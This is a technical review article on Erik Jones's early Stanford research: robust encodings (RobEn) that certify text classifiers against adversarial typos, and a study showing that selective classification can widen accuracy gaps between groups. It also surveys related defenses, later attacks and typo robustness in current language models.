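# Erik Jones's early work on robustness and fairness: robust encodings and selective classification

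## Jones at Stanford and the study of model reliability around 2020

Erik Jones is a machine learning researcher who studies how AI models fail. Before his doctorate, he wrote two papers at Stanford University with computer scientist Percy Liang's research group. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) built text classifiers with a checkable guarantee against deliberate typos. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that letting a model decline to answer when unsure can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

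Jones earned a B.S. in mathematics and an M.S. in computer science at Stanford, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones* page, and then began a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley. By April 2025 he was a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik JONES* (2025) page. The *Erik Jones* page on dblp also lists a 2020 paper with many authors, including Andrew Ng, on a deep learning assistant for classifying liver cancer.

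His co-authors at Stanford had already worked on both problems. Robin Jia and Aditi Raghunathan joined Jones and Liang on the typo paper. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) had trained text models that were provably robust to a very large set of word substitutions. Jones wrote the abstention paper with Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Ananya Kumar and Liang. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), with Koh as joint first author, had trained models to do well on the groups on which they usually perform poorly.

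Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy on a test set, which contains examples they hold back from training. This average can be misleading when someone chooses inputs to cause errors, as spammers do when they misspell words to get past a filter. It can also be misleading when nobody interferes, because many of the errors can fall within a small group of cases without changing the average much.

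### Inputs that an adversary chooses

Jones and colleagues separate three kinds of accuracy. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ a sentence, $y$ its correct label and $p_{\text{task}}$ the distribution that the examples come from. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered examples that the model gets right:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{task}}}\, \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

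The bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. Now let an adversary alter the sentence within fixed rules. The attack surface $B(x)$ is the set of all versions of $x$ that the rules allow. Robust accuracy credits the model with an example only if it is right on every one of them:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{task}}} \min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

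One harmful typo is enough to lose the example. Computing this directly means running the model on all of $B(x)$, which grows exponentially with the length of the text. Jia and colleagues, who let the attacker replace each word with similar ones, counted a median of $10^{31}$ versions of a movie review. So researchers usually run an attack $a$, a search that returns a single altered sentence $a(x)$, and report attack accuracy:

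$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}(f;a) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{task}}}\, \mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y]$$

Since $a(x)$ is only one member of $B(x)$, attack accuracy is always at least as high as robust accuracy, and it can be much higher. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that example, but after a failed attack the model may still be wrong on another member of $B(x)$ that the search did not find.

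A model's accuracy against a particular attack can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this gap on a sentiment task small enough to check completely, with up to three keyboard typos per sentence. One of their defended classifiers scored 74.9% against HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to estimate which changes will do the most damage. When they tried every allowed combination of typos, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence, the score fell to 25.8%. HotFlip therefore missed a successful attack on about 49% of the test sentences. One typo that only the exhaustive search found changed "seen" to "sern" and flipped the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

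Researchers in computer vision had met the same problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. Such a defense looks strong against attacks that follow gradients, but the harmful inputs still exist, and a different attack can find them.

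### The defenses of 2019

The leading text classifiers of the time used BERT, a Transformer network trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned for particular tasks. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tested BERT against an attacker who could swap, drop, add or replace a single character inside a word, trying the options until the prediction flipped. BERT's accuracy on movie-review sentiment fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. The accuracy of a weaker model that looks up whole words fell less, from 79.2% to 58.6%. That model treats most misspellings as the same unknown word, whereas BERT splits words into pieces, so each misspelling gives it a different input and the attacker has more options to try.

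The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, under the defenses that Pruthi and colleagues compared.

| Defense | No attack | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Typo corrector | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Data augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the training examples. It takes little extra work, but here it made the results slightly worse. A few random typos cover almost none of the possible attacks, and random sampling will rarely find the worst typo, which is the one an adversary looks for. Pruthi and colleagues also noticed that the model learned its altered training examples well but still failed when the attack changed words it had not seen in training.

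Adversarial training replaces the random copies with harmful ones. At each step the developer searches for the alteration that raises the loss $\ell$ the most, and trains on that:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} \ell_\theta(\tilde{x},y)\Big]$$

This works fairly well with images because one can change pixel values in small steps along the gradient, which isn't possible with letters. Jones and colleagues point out a further problem with BERT, which can split two misspellings of a word into different numbers of pieces, so a gradient search has no fixed input to move through. The remaining option was what the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) classes as black-box training, in which the developer trains an ordinary model on adversarial samples instead of building the perturbation into its loss. Compared with no defense, this gained 1.2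 points against one typo but did worse against two. Any such training also depends on how well its search finds adversarial samples, so a stronger attack may defeat it.

Certified training does without the search. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used interval bound propagation. In the version for word swaps, the method takes the word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network) of a word and all its allowed replacements, and puts the smallest possible box around them. It then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take for any input in the box. The result is an upper bound $u$ on the loss that any combination of swaps could cause. Training minimizes a mixture of this bound and the ordinary loss $f$, with a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

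$$\min_\theta \sum_{z} (1-\kappa)\, f(z,\theta) + \kappa\, u(z,\theta)$$

If the correct label still scores highest under the bound, no attack within the attack surface can succeed on that example. The share of examples certified this way is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. For the best model of Jia and colleagues on movie reviews, these bounds were 74.2% and 75.0%, so its robust accuracy is known to within a point. A model trained with data augmentation scored only about 35% against the same attack. The certified model's robustness came at the expense of standard accuracy, which was 81%, compared with 89% after normal training.

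The bounds are loose, and they get looser with depth. Interval arithmetic lets every quantity vary independently. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, it places $x-x$ between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. This looseness builds up from layer to layer, and Huang and colleagues kept to shallow networks. Transformers are harder still, because their self-attention layers multiply uncertain quantities by each other and mix information from every position in the sentence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published the first verification method for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. Its bounds are much tighter than plain intervals, but it certifies robustness to small shifts in word vectors, not to typos. Jones and colleagues judged the available bounds for BERT to be vacuous. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*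 (2022) later reported that interval bounds on BERT were too loose to use. Researchers are still working on the problem, for instance in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

Certified and adversarial training also have to be repeated for every task. The typo corrector of Pruthi and colleagues avoids this because developers can train it separately and place it in front of different classifiers. It is a recurrent network that receives each word as a first letter, a last letter and an unordered bag of the letters between, and uses the surrounding sentence to predict the intended word. The most accurate fallback for words it doesn't recognize was a second corrector with a larger vocabulary, which lowered the word error rate to 6.9%. Replacing those words with a neutral "a" gave an error rate of 10.6%, but BERT was more accurate under one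 typo with this fallback (75.0%) than with the second corrector (73.0%).

Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which is the number of distinct inputs an attacker can pass to the classifier by varying a typo, divided by the number of variations tried. A corrector that often makes the same mistake gives the attacker fewer options than one that rarely makes mistakes but makes many different ones.

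Their corrector was the best of the four defenses for BERT, but it had no guarantee beyond very small attacks. When Jones and colleagues let the adversary put a typo in every word, BERT with the corrector averaged 35.3% accuracy across six tasks. They searched only some of the possible attacks, so the robust accuracy is no higher than this. Checking every possible attack is infeasible as long as different misspellings may lead to different corrections.

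Jia and colleagues had briefly considered a blunter approach, giving all interchangeable words one shared representation so that swapping them would have no effect. They dropped the idea because chains of similar words in their lists would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single class that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Jones and his co-authors made a version of it work for typos.

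### Errors that fall on one group

Even without an adversary, a model with high average accuracy can do badly on some groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. It got 94.8% right on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. On a test set with the same mix, a model could misclassify every blond man and lose less than a percentage point of average accuracy.

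Such failures often come from a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in most of the data but fails for some groups. The abstention paper's running example is pleural effusion, excess fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. In the data, most patients with an effusion therefore have a drain and most patients without an effusion don't, so a model can score well by detecting the drain instead of the fluid. The Stanford AI Lab post on the paper divides the patients into four groups. The shortcut gives the right answer for patients with both an effusion and a drain, and for those with neither. It fails for patients with a drain but no effusion, and for those with an effusion but no drain. Patients in the last group have not been treated yet, and the diagnosis matters most for them.

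The evidence for this shortcut came from pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a different condition that doctors also treat with a drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed a model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then scored the groups separately by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the positive test cases had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected the model's performance on patients already being treated.

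That gap alone doesn't prove that the model was detecting drains, since untreated cases might also be subtler. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) has better evidence. Pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data by the presence of drains.

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, attacks the problem during training. The developer defines a group for each combination of label and suspect feature, such as effusion without a drain. Standard training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

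$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y)) \mid g\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over the training examples in a group. Robust accuracy uses the worst version of each example, while this objective uses the average over the worst group.

The new objective did little by itself. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network can fit nearly every training example in every group, which leaves no worst group to improve, and worst-group test accuracy on the hair task stayed at 41.1%. They had to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by strongly penalizing large weights or by ending training early. Group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3%, with an average accuracy of 91.8%. Standard training with early stopping reached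 only 25.0% on the worst group, so the improvement required both the new objective and a limit on fitting.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to define the groups first. Hospital records don't list everything that can make a model fail. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticizes audits that split patients by recorded categories on these grounds, because the records don't capture differences in the image signal itself. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same underlying problem in newer models that process images and text together, which fail on particular findings.

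### Letting the model abstain

Selective classification lets a model abstain on inputs where it is likely to be wrong. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. The model makes a prediction $\hat{y}(x)$ with a confidence $\hat{c}(x)$, and it abstains whenever the confidence is below a threshold $\tau$. In medicine, a doctor would take over those cases. The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of an X-ray that a model wrongly reads as negative with a confidence of 0.7. The model would abstain at a threshold of 0.8 but give the wrong answer at 0.6.

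The confidence usually comes from the probability $\hat{p}$ that the model assigns to its own answer. With two classes, Jones and colleagues define it as

$$\hat{c}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

which is 0 when the model is split evenly and grows as $\hat{p}$ approaches 1. Two numbers then describe a selective classifier at a given threshold:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{P}[\hat{c}(x)\ge\tau], \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \mathbb{P}[\hat{y}(x)=y \mid \hat{c}(x)\ge\tau]$$

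Coverage is the share of examples on which the model predicts, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those examples. At $\tau=0$ the model predicts on every example, so coverage is full and selective accuracy equals standard accuracy. A higher threshold lowers coverage and generally raises average selective accuracy, since confident predictions tend to be right more often. One can also compute both numbers within a group, and the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage.

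Abstention seems likely to help the worst group most, because that group has the most errors to remove. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right in one group and 60 of 100 in another, and abstaining removes half of the wrong answers in each group and none of the right ones. Accuracy then rises from 90% to about 95% (90 of 95) in the better group and from 60% to 75% (60 of 80) in the worse one, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 20. This calculation assumes that the confidence score picks out errors equally well in both groups.

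## Robust encodings against adversarial typos

RobEn, the defense that Jones and colleagues built, only has to give a word and its misspellings the same code, and several words may share that code. This is easier than correcting typos, which requires identifying the word the writer meant. A wrong correction can change the classifier's answer.

A RobEn classifier has two parts. The encoder $\alpha$ is a fixed function that turns a sentence into a sequence of codes, and the classifier $g$ reads only the codes:

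$$f_\alpha(x) = g(\alpha(x))$$

Developers build the encoder once, from word frequencies and the rules for allowed typos, without looking at any particular task. For each task, they encode the training sentences and train $g$ on the encodings as usual. The method doesn't require computing bounds through the layers of $g$, so $g$ can have any architecture, including BERT.

The encoder also makes robust accuracy easy to compute. Let $B_\alpha(x)$ be the set of encodings that the variants of a sentence can produce:

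$$B_\alpha(x) = \{\alpha(\tilde{x}) : \tilde{x}\in B(x)\}$$

A sentence with billions of variants can have only one or a few encodings, so its robustness can be checked by running $g$ on each encoding. If $g$ is right on all of them, no typo in the attack surface can cause an error, because every variant maps to an encoding that $g$ has already classified correctly. This check gives the exact robust accuracy rather than a bound.

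### One typo in every word

The adversary may make one edit inside each word: insert a lowercase letter, delete or replace a letter, or swap two adjacent letters. The first and last letters must stay the same, a rule that Pruthi and colleagues had also used and that comes from research on how people read misspelled words. Since every word can have its own typo, "the movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable".

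The word "the" has 78 versions under these rules: 51 insertions, 25 replacements, one deletion and the word itself. "Was" also has 78, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390. Multiplying these gives 431,842,320 versions of a sentence made of those four words. The movie reviews in the experiments average $10^{97}$ versions each. They average about 5 million under the rules of Pruthi and colleagues, who let the adversary change at most two words.

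### Stability and fidelity

The encoder treats each word separately, so designing it means sorting a vocabulary into clusters of words that share a code. Jones and colleagues used a vocabulary of 100,000 common English words. A misspelling that isn't in the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. A string that is not an allowed typo of any vocabulary word gets a special code for unknown words.

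A good clustering needs stability, which means that the typos of a word lead to few different codes. Let $\rho(w)$ be the frequency of word $w$, and let $B_\pi(w)$ be the set of codes that $w$ and its typos can receive. Then

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|$$

The best possible value is −1, reached when each word shares a single code with all its typos. Putting the whole vocabulary into one cluster would achieve this, but the classifier could not then distinguish between sentences of the same length.

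The encoding therefore also needs fidelity, which means keeping enough information for the classifier to do its task. Tasks differ in what they need, so Jones and colleagues used a general substitute that penalizes any merging of words, and penalizes it more when the words are common. Each word $i$ has a vector $\vec v_i$ with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. A cluster's vector $\vec\mu$ is the average of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency. Fidelity measures how far the words lie from the vectors of their clusters, where $c(i)$ is the cluster of word $i$:

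$$\mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(w_i)\,\lVert \vec v_i - \vec\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

If two words with frequencies $a$ and $b$ form a cluster, fidelity falls by $2ab/(a+b)$, which is at most twice the rarer word's frequency. Merging a rare word into a common one therefore reduces fidelity only slightly. This matches training, where the classifier learns to treat the shared code as the common word and errs mainly on the rare one.

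The combined objective is

$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$$

with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Jones and colleagues write in places of minimizing $\Phi$, but both terms are costs with a minus sign, so higher values are better and the goal is to maximize it.

Jones and his coauthors built two encoders. The connected-component encoder is based on stability alone. It links any two words that share a typo and puts each chain of linked words into one cluster. The agglomerative encoder uses both terms of $\Phi$. It starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger raises $\Phi$ the most, until no merger would raise it.

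An invented three-word vocabulary shows the difference. Its words are "at", "about" and "abet", with frequencies 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and $\gamma = 0.3$. The typo "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", and "abot" could come from "abet" or "about". "At" and "about" share no typo.

| Clusters | Stab | Fid | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {at}, {about}, {abet} | −1.04 | 0 | −0.728 |
| {at}, {about, abet} | −1.02 | −0.038 | −0.725 |
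| {at, about, abet} | −1.00 | −0.495 | −0.849 |

With separate clusters, "abet" can end up with three codes, because its typo "aet" gets the code of "at", its typo "abot" gets the code of "about", and typos unique to "abet" keep its own code. Stability is therefore −(0.60 × 1 + 0.38 × 1 + 0.02 × 3) = −1.04. Merging "abet" with "about" removes one of the three codes and reduces fidelity only slightly, so $\Phi$ rises slightly, to −0.7254. Merging "abet" with "at" would give −0.7256. Merging all three would give the two common words the same code and lower $\Phi$ to −0.849, so the algorithm stops at two clusters.

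The connected-component encoder would merge all three words, since "abet" links the other two. The agglomerative encoder would merge all three only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.04, and it would merge none of them if $\gamma$ were above about 0.34. For the real vocabulary, Jones and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.3$ because it gave the highest robust accuracy on a development set of movie reviews.

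### Results on six tasks

Jones and colleagues tested the encoders on six tasks from GLUE, a standard language-understanding benchmark. The tasks are to judge whether a movie review is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing (MRPC and QQP), whether one statement follows from another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). They used the same encoder for all six tasks and fine-tuned BERT on the encoded text of each. They encoded each cluster as its most frequent word, so BERT still received English words and could use what it had learned in pretraining.

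The table compares agglomerative RobEn with plain BERT and with BERT behind the typo corrector of Pruthi and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Task | BERT, standard | RobEn, standard | RobEn, robust | BERT, attack | Corrector, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 8.7 | 53.2 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 17.4 | 52.0 |
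| MNLI | 84.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 | 0.7 | 32.3 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 59.2 | 49.8 | 1.8 | 21.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 6.6 | 35.3 |

RobEn averages 71.3% robust accuracy, 36 points above the typo corrector's 35.3%, and the true gap is at least that large. RobEn's figure is exact, except that Jones and colleagues counted as failures the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000 possible encodings. The corrector's figure is its accuracy against a weak attack that changed one word at a time and tried only a few typos for each, so it is an upper limit on the corrector's robust accuracy. RobEn scored 73.4% against the same attack.

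RobEn lowers standard accuracy by 10.1 points on average, with losses ranging from 3.9 points on MRPC to 15.5 on MNLI. The corrector also lowers standard accuracy, to an average of 78.2%, only 2.1 points above RobEn's.

RobEn's weakest result is on RTE. The task has two possible answers, so a program that always gave the same one would be right about half the time, regardless of typos. RobEn's 49.8% accuracy is no better. Plain BERT does far worse under attack, but there would still be no practical reason to use RobEn on this task.

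Stability varies across tasks. On SST-2, 66% of the test sentences have a single possible encoding, compared with 25% on RTE. The connected-component encoder raises these shares to 87% and 40%, but it merges more words and averages 72.7% standard and 70.0% robust accuracy, both lower than the agglomerative encoder's. Limiting the adversary to a few words wouldn't raise accuracy much, because on every task changing four words lowers it to the robust accuracy measured with no limit.

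The method works better against some attacks than others. Jones and colleagues also considered an adversary who can rearrange the inner letters of every word in any order. Scrambling doesn't change a word's first letter, last letter or alphabetical list of inner letters, so these can serve as its code. Two words share a code only if one is such a scrambling of the other, as with "trial" and "trail". A search for harmful scramblings cut plain BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. BERT with connected-component codes had a standard and robust accuracy of 81.4%, the same for both because scrambling never changes the code.

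### Edits outside the attack surface

These guarantees cover only edits the rules allow. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, tested what happens when an attacker breaks those rules. They trained BERT on the agglomerative codes for SST-2 and attacked it with their own search method, Charmer. They first kept five restrictions drawn from the work of Pruthi and Jones, then dropped one at a time. The table gives the attack's success rate, in percent, against RobEn and against the typo corrector.

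| Restriction dropped | RobEn | Typo corrector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 70.34 |
| No edits to words under four letters | 0.96 | 74.61 |
| No second edit to the same word | 5.46 | 74.09 |
| Last letter fixed | 71.72 | 93.91 |
| First letter fixed | 88.93 | 98.58 |
| Lowercase English letters only | 98.09 | 99.22 |

The jump from 0.96% to 98.09% is therefore due to RobEn itself and to the rule that edits may involve only lowercase English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite inserting or deleting blank spaces as a simple change that real attackers use but such rules exclude. With all five restrictions removed, the attack succeeded every time against both defenses.

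The design explains most of this pattern. RobEn's attack surface already included short words, so letting the attacker change them made no difference. RobEn doesn't guarantee robustness to two edits in one word, but many of the resulting strings apparently still fall in the right cluster. An edit that changes the first letter or splits a word can produce a string that the encoder doesn't recognize or assigns to a different word, and the classifier then loses the original word.

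Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that defenses of this kind give a false sense of robustness. This is a fair criticism of the attack surface, because its rules keep each word readable, while a spammer only needs the message as a whole to be readable and can spoil a word or two. But the criticism isn't evidence against the guarantee, which doesn't cover changes to spaces or first letters. RobEn also differs from the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke, which failed against changes they were supposed to withstand. Within the original rules, Charmer almost never succeeded against RobEn, while it beat the typo corrector on 70% of sentences.

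One could in principle build the encoder for a wider attack surface, but more words would then share typos. If the first letter could change, "good" and "food" would be typos of each other, and merging them would improve stability. Chains of such links would grow, as they did when Jia and colleagues considered shared representations for similar words. Typos involving spaces are harder still to handle, because a word-by-word encoder relies on known word boundaries.

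Abad Rocamora and colleagues see more promise in adversarial training. When they trained BERT on Charmer's attacks, the success rate of a single edit anywhere in the sentence fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, and standard accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. Their method reduces standard accuracy less than RobEn does and covers more kinds of edits.

### Certificates for wider edits

Later work on guarantees mostly allows any kind of edit but limits the number. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, count insertions, deletions and replacements of characters anywhere in the text, including at word boundaries. Their method, LipsLev, calculates the most that one edit can change the classifier's margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If $g(x)$ is the margin and $G$ is the most that one edit can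 change it, then no attack with up to

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{g(x)}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits can put the rival ahead. A margin of 2.5 with $G = 1$, for instance, is safe against two edits. The smallest $k$ over all rival classes applies to the text as a whole. The check takes a single run of the model, but it works only for convolutional networks, a simpler type than BERT, and the guarantees are weak. On a news classification task, the method verified 38.8% of examples against one edit and 13.9% against two.

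Randomized smoothing works with larger models. The developer runs the classifier on thousands of copies of a text, deletes words at random from each copy, and takes the most common answer. At a deletion rate of 90%, a word changed by an attacker remains in only a tenth of the copies, so it can affect only a tenth of the votes. If $p$ is the deletion rate, replacing $r$ words can change the winner's share of the vote by at most $1-p^r$. At 90%, even a unanimous result is guaranteed to hold against at most six changed words.

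*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raised this limit by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts. In one setting, its version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, detected spam with 97.7% accuracy. Its predictions were safe against changes to an average of 11.6 words in emails averaging 228 words. On Yelp reviews, where the model predicts one of five ratings, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 57.0% and the guarantee covered changes to about one word.

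AdaptDel counts changes by word, so an altered word counts as one change no matter how many of its characters differ, and splitting a word with a space counts as two. RobEn allows a typo in every word but only one small edit in each, so neither guarantee includes the other. AdaptDel's guarantee holds only with 95% statistical confidence, and it took 5,000 runs of the model per text. Some certificates, including ones for edit distance, need about 2,000 runs, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation.

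### Typos in current language models

Large language models read typos much better than BERT did, and *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites tests in which GPT-4 came close to human resilience. But ordinary typos still cause errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped one random letter in 10% of the words in questions from four reasoning tests. The average accuracy of GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. The study used only 100 questions per test, so part of the difference between the two modes may be chance. These typos weren't chosen to cause errors, so an adversary could probably do more damage with the same number.

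Larger models are not reliably less vulnerable to typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports noticeable performance losses in both small and large models among the 18 it covers, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and in a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The effect depends on the task. In *LANTERN* (2026), typos steadily lowered the scores of small open models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but had no clear effect on their scores on GPQA, which has harder science questions.

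Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to the splitting of misspelled words into unusual pieces, which also made BERT vulnerable. Fillers such as "um", which lengthen a question without breaking up its words, did almost no harm. But a mistyped number is usually still a valid number, so neither a person nor a model could know what the writer meant. In math problems, a typo in a number turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 33% for typos elsewhere.

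Correcting the text first did not solve the problem. Spell-checking recovered 30% of the lost accuracy at best, and lowered accuracy further when letters were swapped. When Zhu and colleagues asked a Llama model to repair reading-comprehension questions before answering them, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the answer depended on. They conclude that robustness has to be part of how a model represents text, before misspelled words break into pieces. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares one candidate, a model that reads text as an image, with BERT on versions of SST-2 and MNLI full of typos.

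RobEn also changes the representation before it reaches the classifier, but its codes would be hard to use in a chatbot, because a model that has to answer questions or write text usually needs to distinguish between similar words, while a sentiment classifier often doesn't.

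## Selective classification and gaps between groups

In the abstention paper, Jones and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence predicts its errors equally well in every group. They chose five datasets where earlier studies had found that models relied on spurious correlations, and defined one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. They used the groups only to evaluate the models.

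| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Usual worst group | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion on an X-ray | Support device, such as a chest drain | Effusion without a device | Mixed |
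| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | "Neither" pairs with a negation word | Rises slowly |

Two of the datasets have unusually strong shortcuts by design. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. For CheXpert-device, Jones and colleagues resampled real X-rays so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of the training examples. The results on these two datasets therefore show what abstention can do when a shortcut is strong, but they don't show how often this happens in a hospital.

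They measured confidence in two ways. The main one was softmax response, the usual probability-based score. The other was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model ten times with some units randomly switched off and assigns higher confidence when the answer's probability varies less across runs. Both gave the same pattern, though dropout did slightly worse.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but worst-group accuracy rose much less, if at all. On CelebA, accuracy fell for the worst group, blond men, so the model was more likely to be wrong about them when it was more confident. On three other datasets, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the gains there were no more than 10 points until coverage was so low that few predictions remained to measure. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all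 examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

### The group-agnostic reference

Some of this could simply reflect where the groups started. To separate that from the quality of the confidence score, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a group-agnostic reference. At every threshold the reference makes as many right and wrong predictions as the real model, but it picks them at random from all the examples that the model gets right or wrong at full coverage. Suppose that at some threshold the model still answers a share $r_C$ of the examples it gets right and a share $r_I$ of those it gets wrong. A group with full-coverage accuracy $a$ then has a reference accuracy of

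$$\tilde{A} = \frac{a\,r_C}{a\,r_C + (1-a)\,r_I}$$

A model that abstains on half of its errors in each group and on none of its correct answers would match its reference exactly. Nobody could deploy the reference, since it needs the correct labels, but it is a modest standard because it only spreads abstentions evenly across groups. Jones and colleagues also built a "Robin Hood" reference, which keeps correct answers from the worst group first and so shows the most that abstention could help that group.

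On the worst group, the real models did much worse than even the group-agnostic reference, so their confidence scores were worse at catching errors in that group than elsewhere. This doesn't always mean that the gap between groups grew compared with full coverage, because a group can do worse than the reference and still narrow the gap slightly.

### Why confidence fails the worst group

The explanation depends on the margin, which is the model's confidence $\hat{c}(x)$ when it is right and $-\hat{c}(x)$ when it is wrong. A confident mistake has a large negative margin. With a threshold $\tau$, the model abstains on margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, gets those above $\tau$ right and gets those below $-\tau$ wrong. If $F(t)$ is the share of examples with a margin of at most $t$, selective accuracy is

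$$A_F(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

Raising the threshold slightly removes right answers with margins near $\tau$ and wrong answers with margins near $-\tau$. Accuracy rises if this removes a larger fraction of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. With $f$ as the density of the margins, the condition is

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \ge \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

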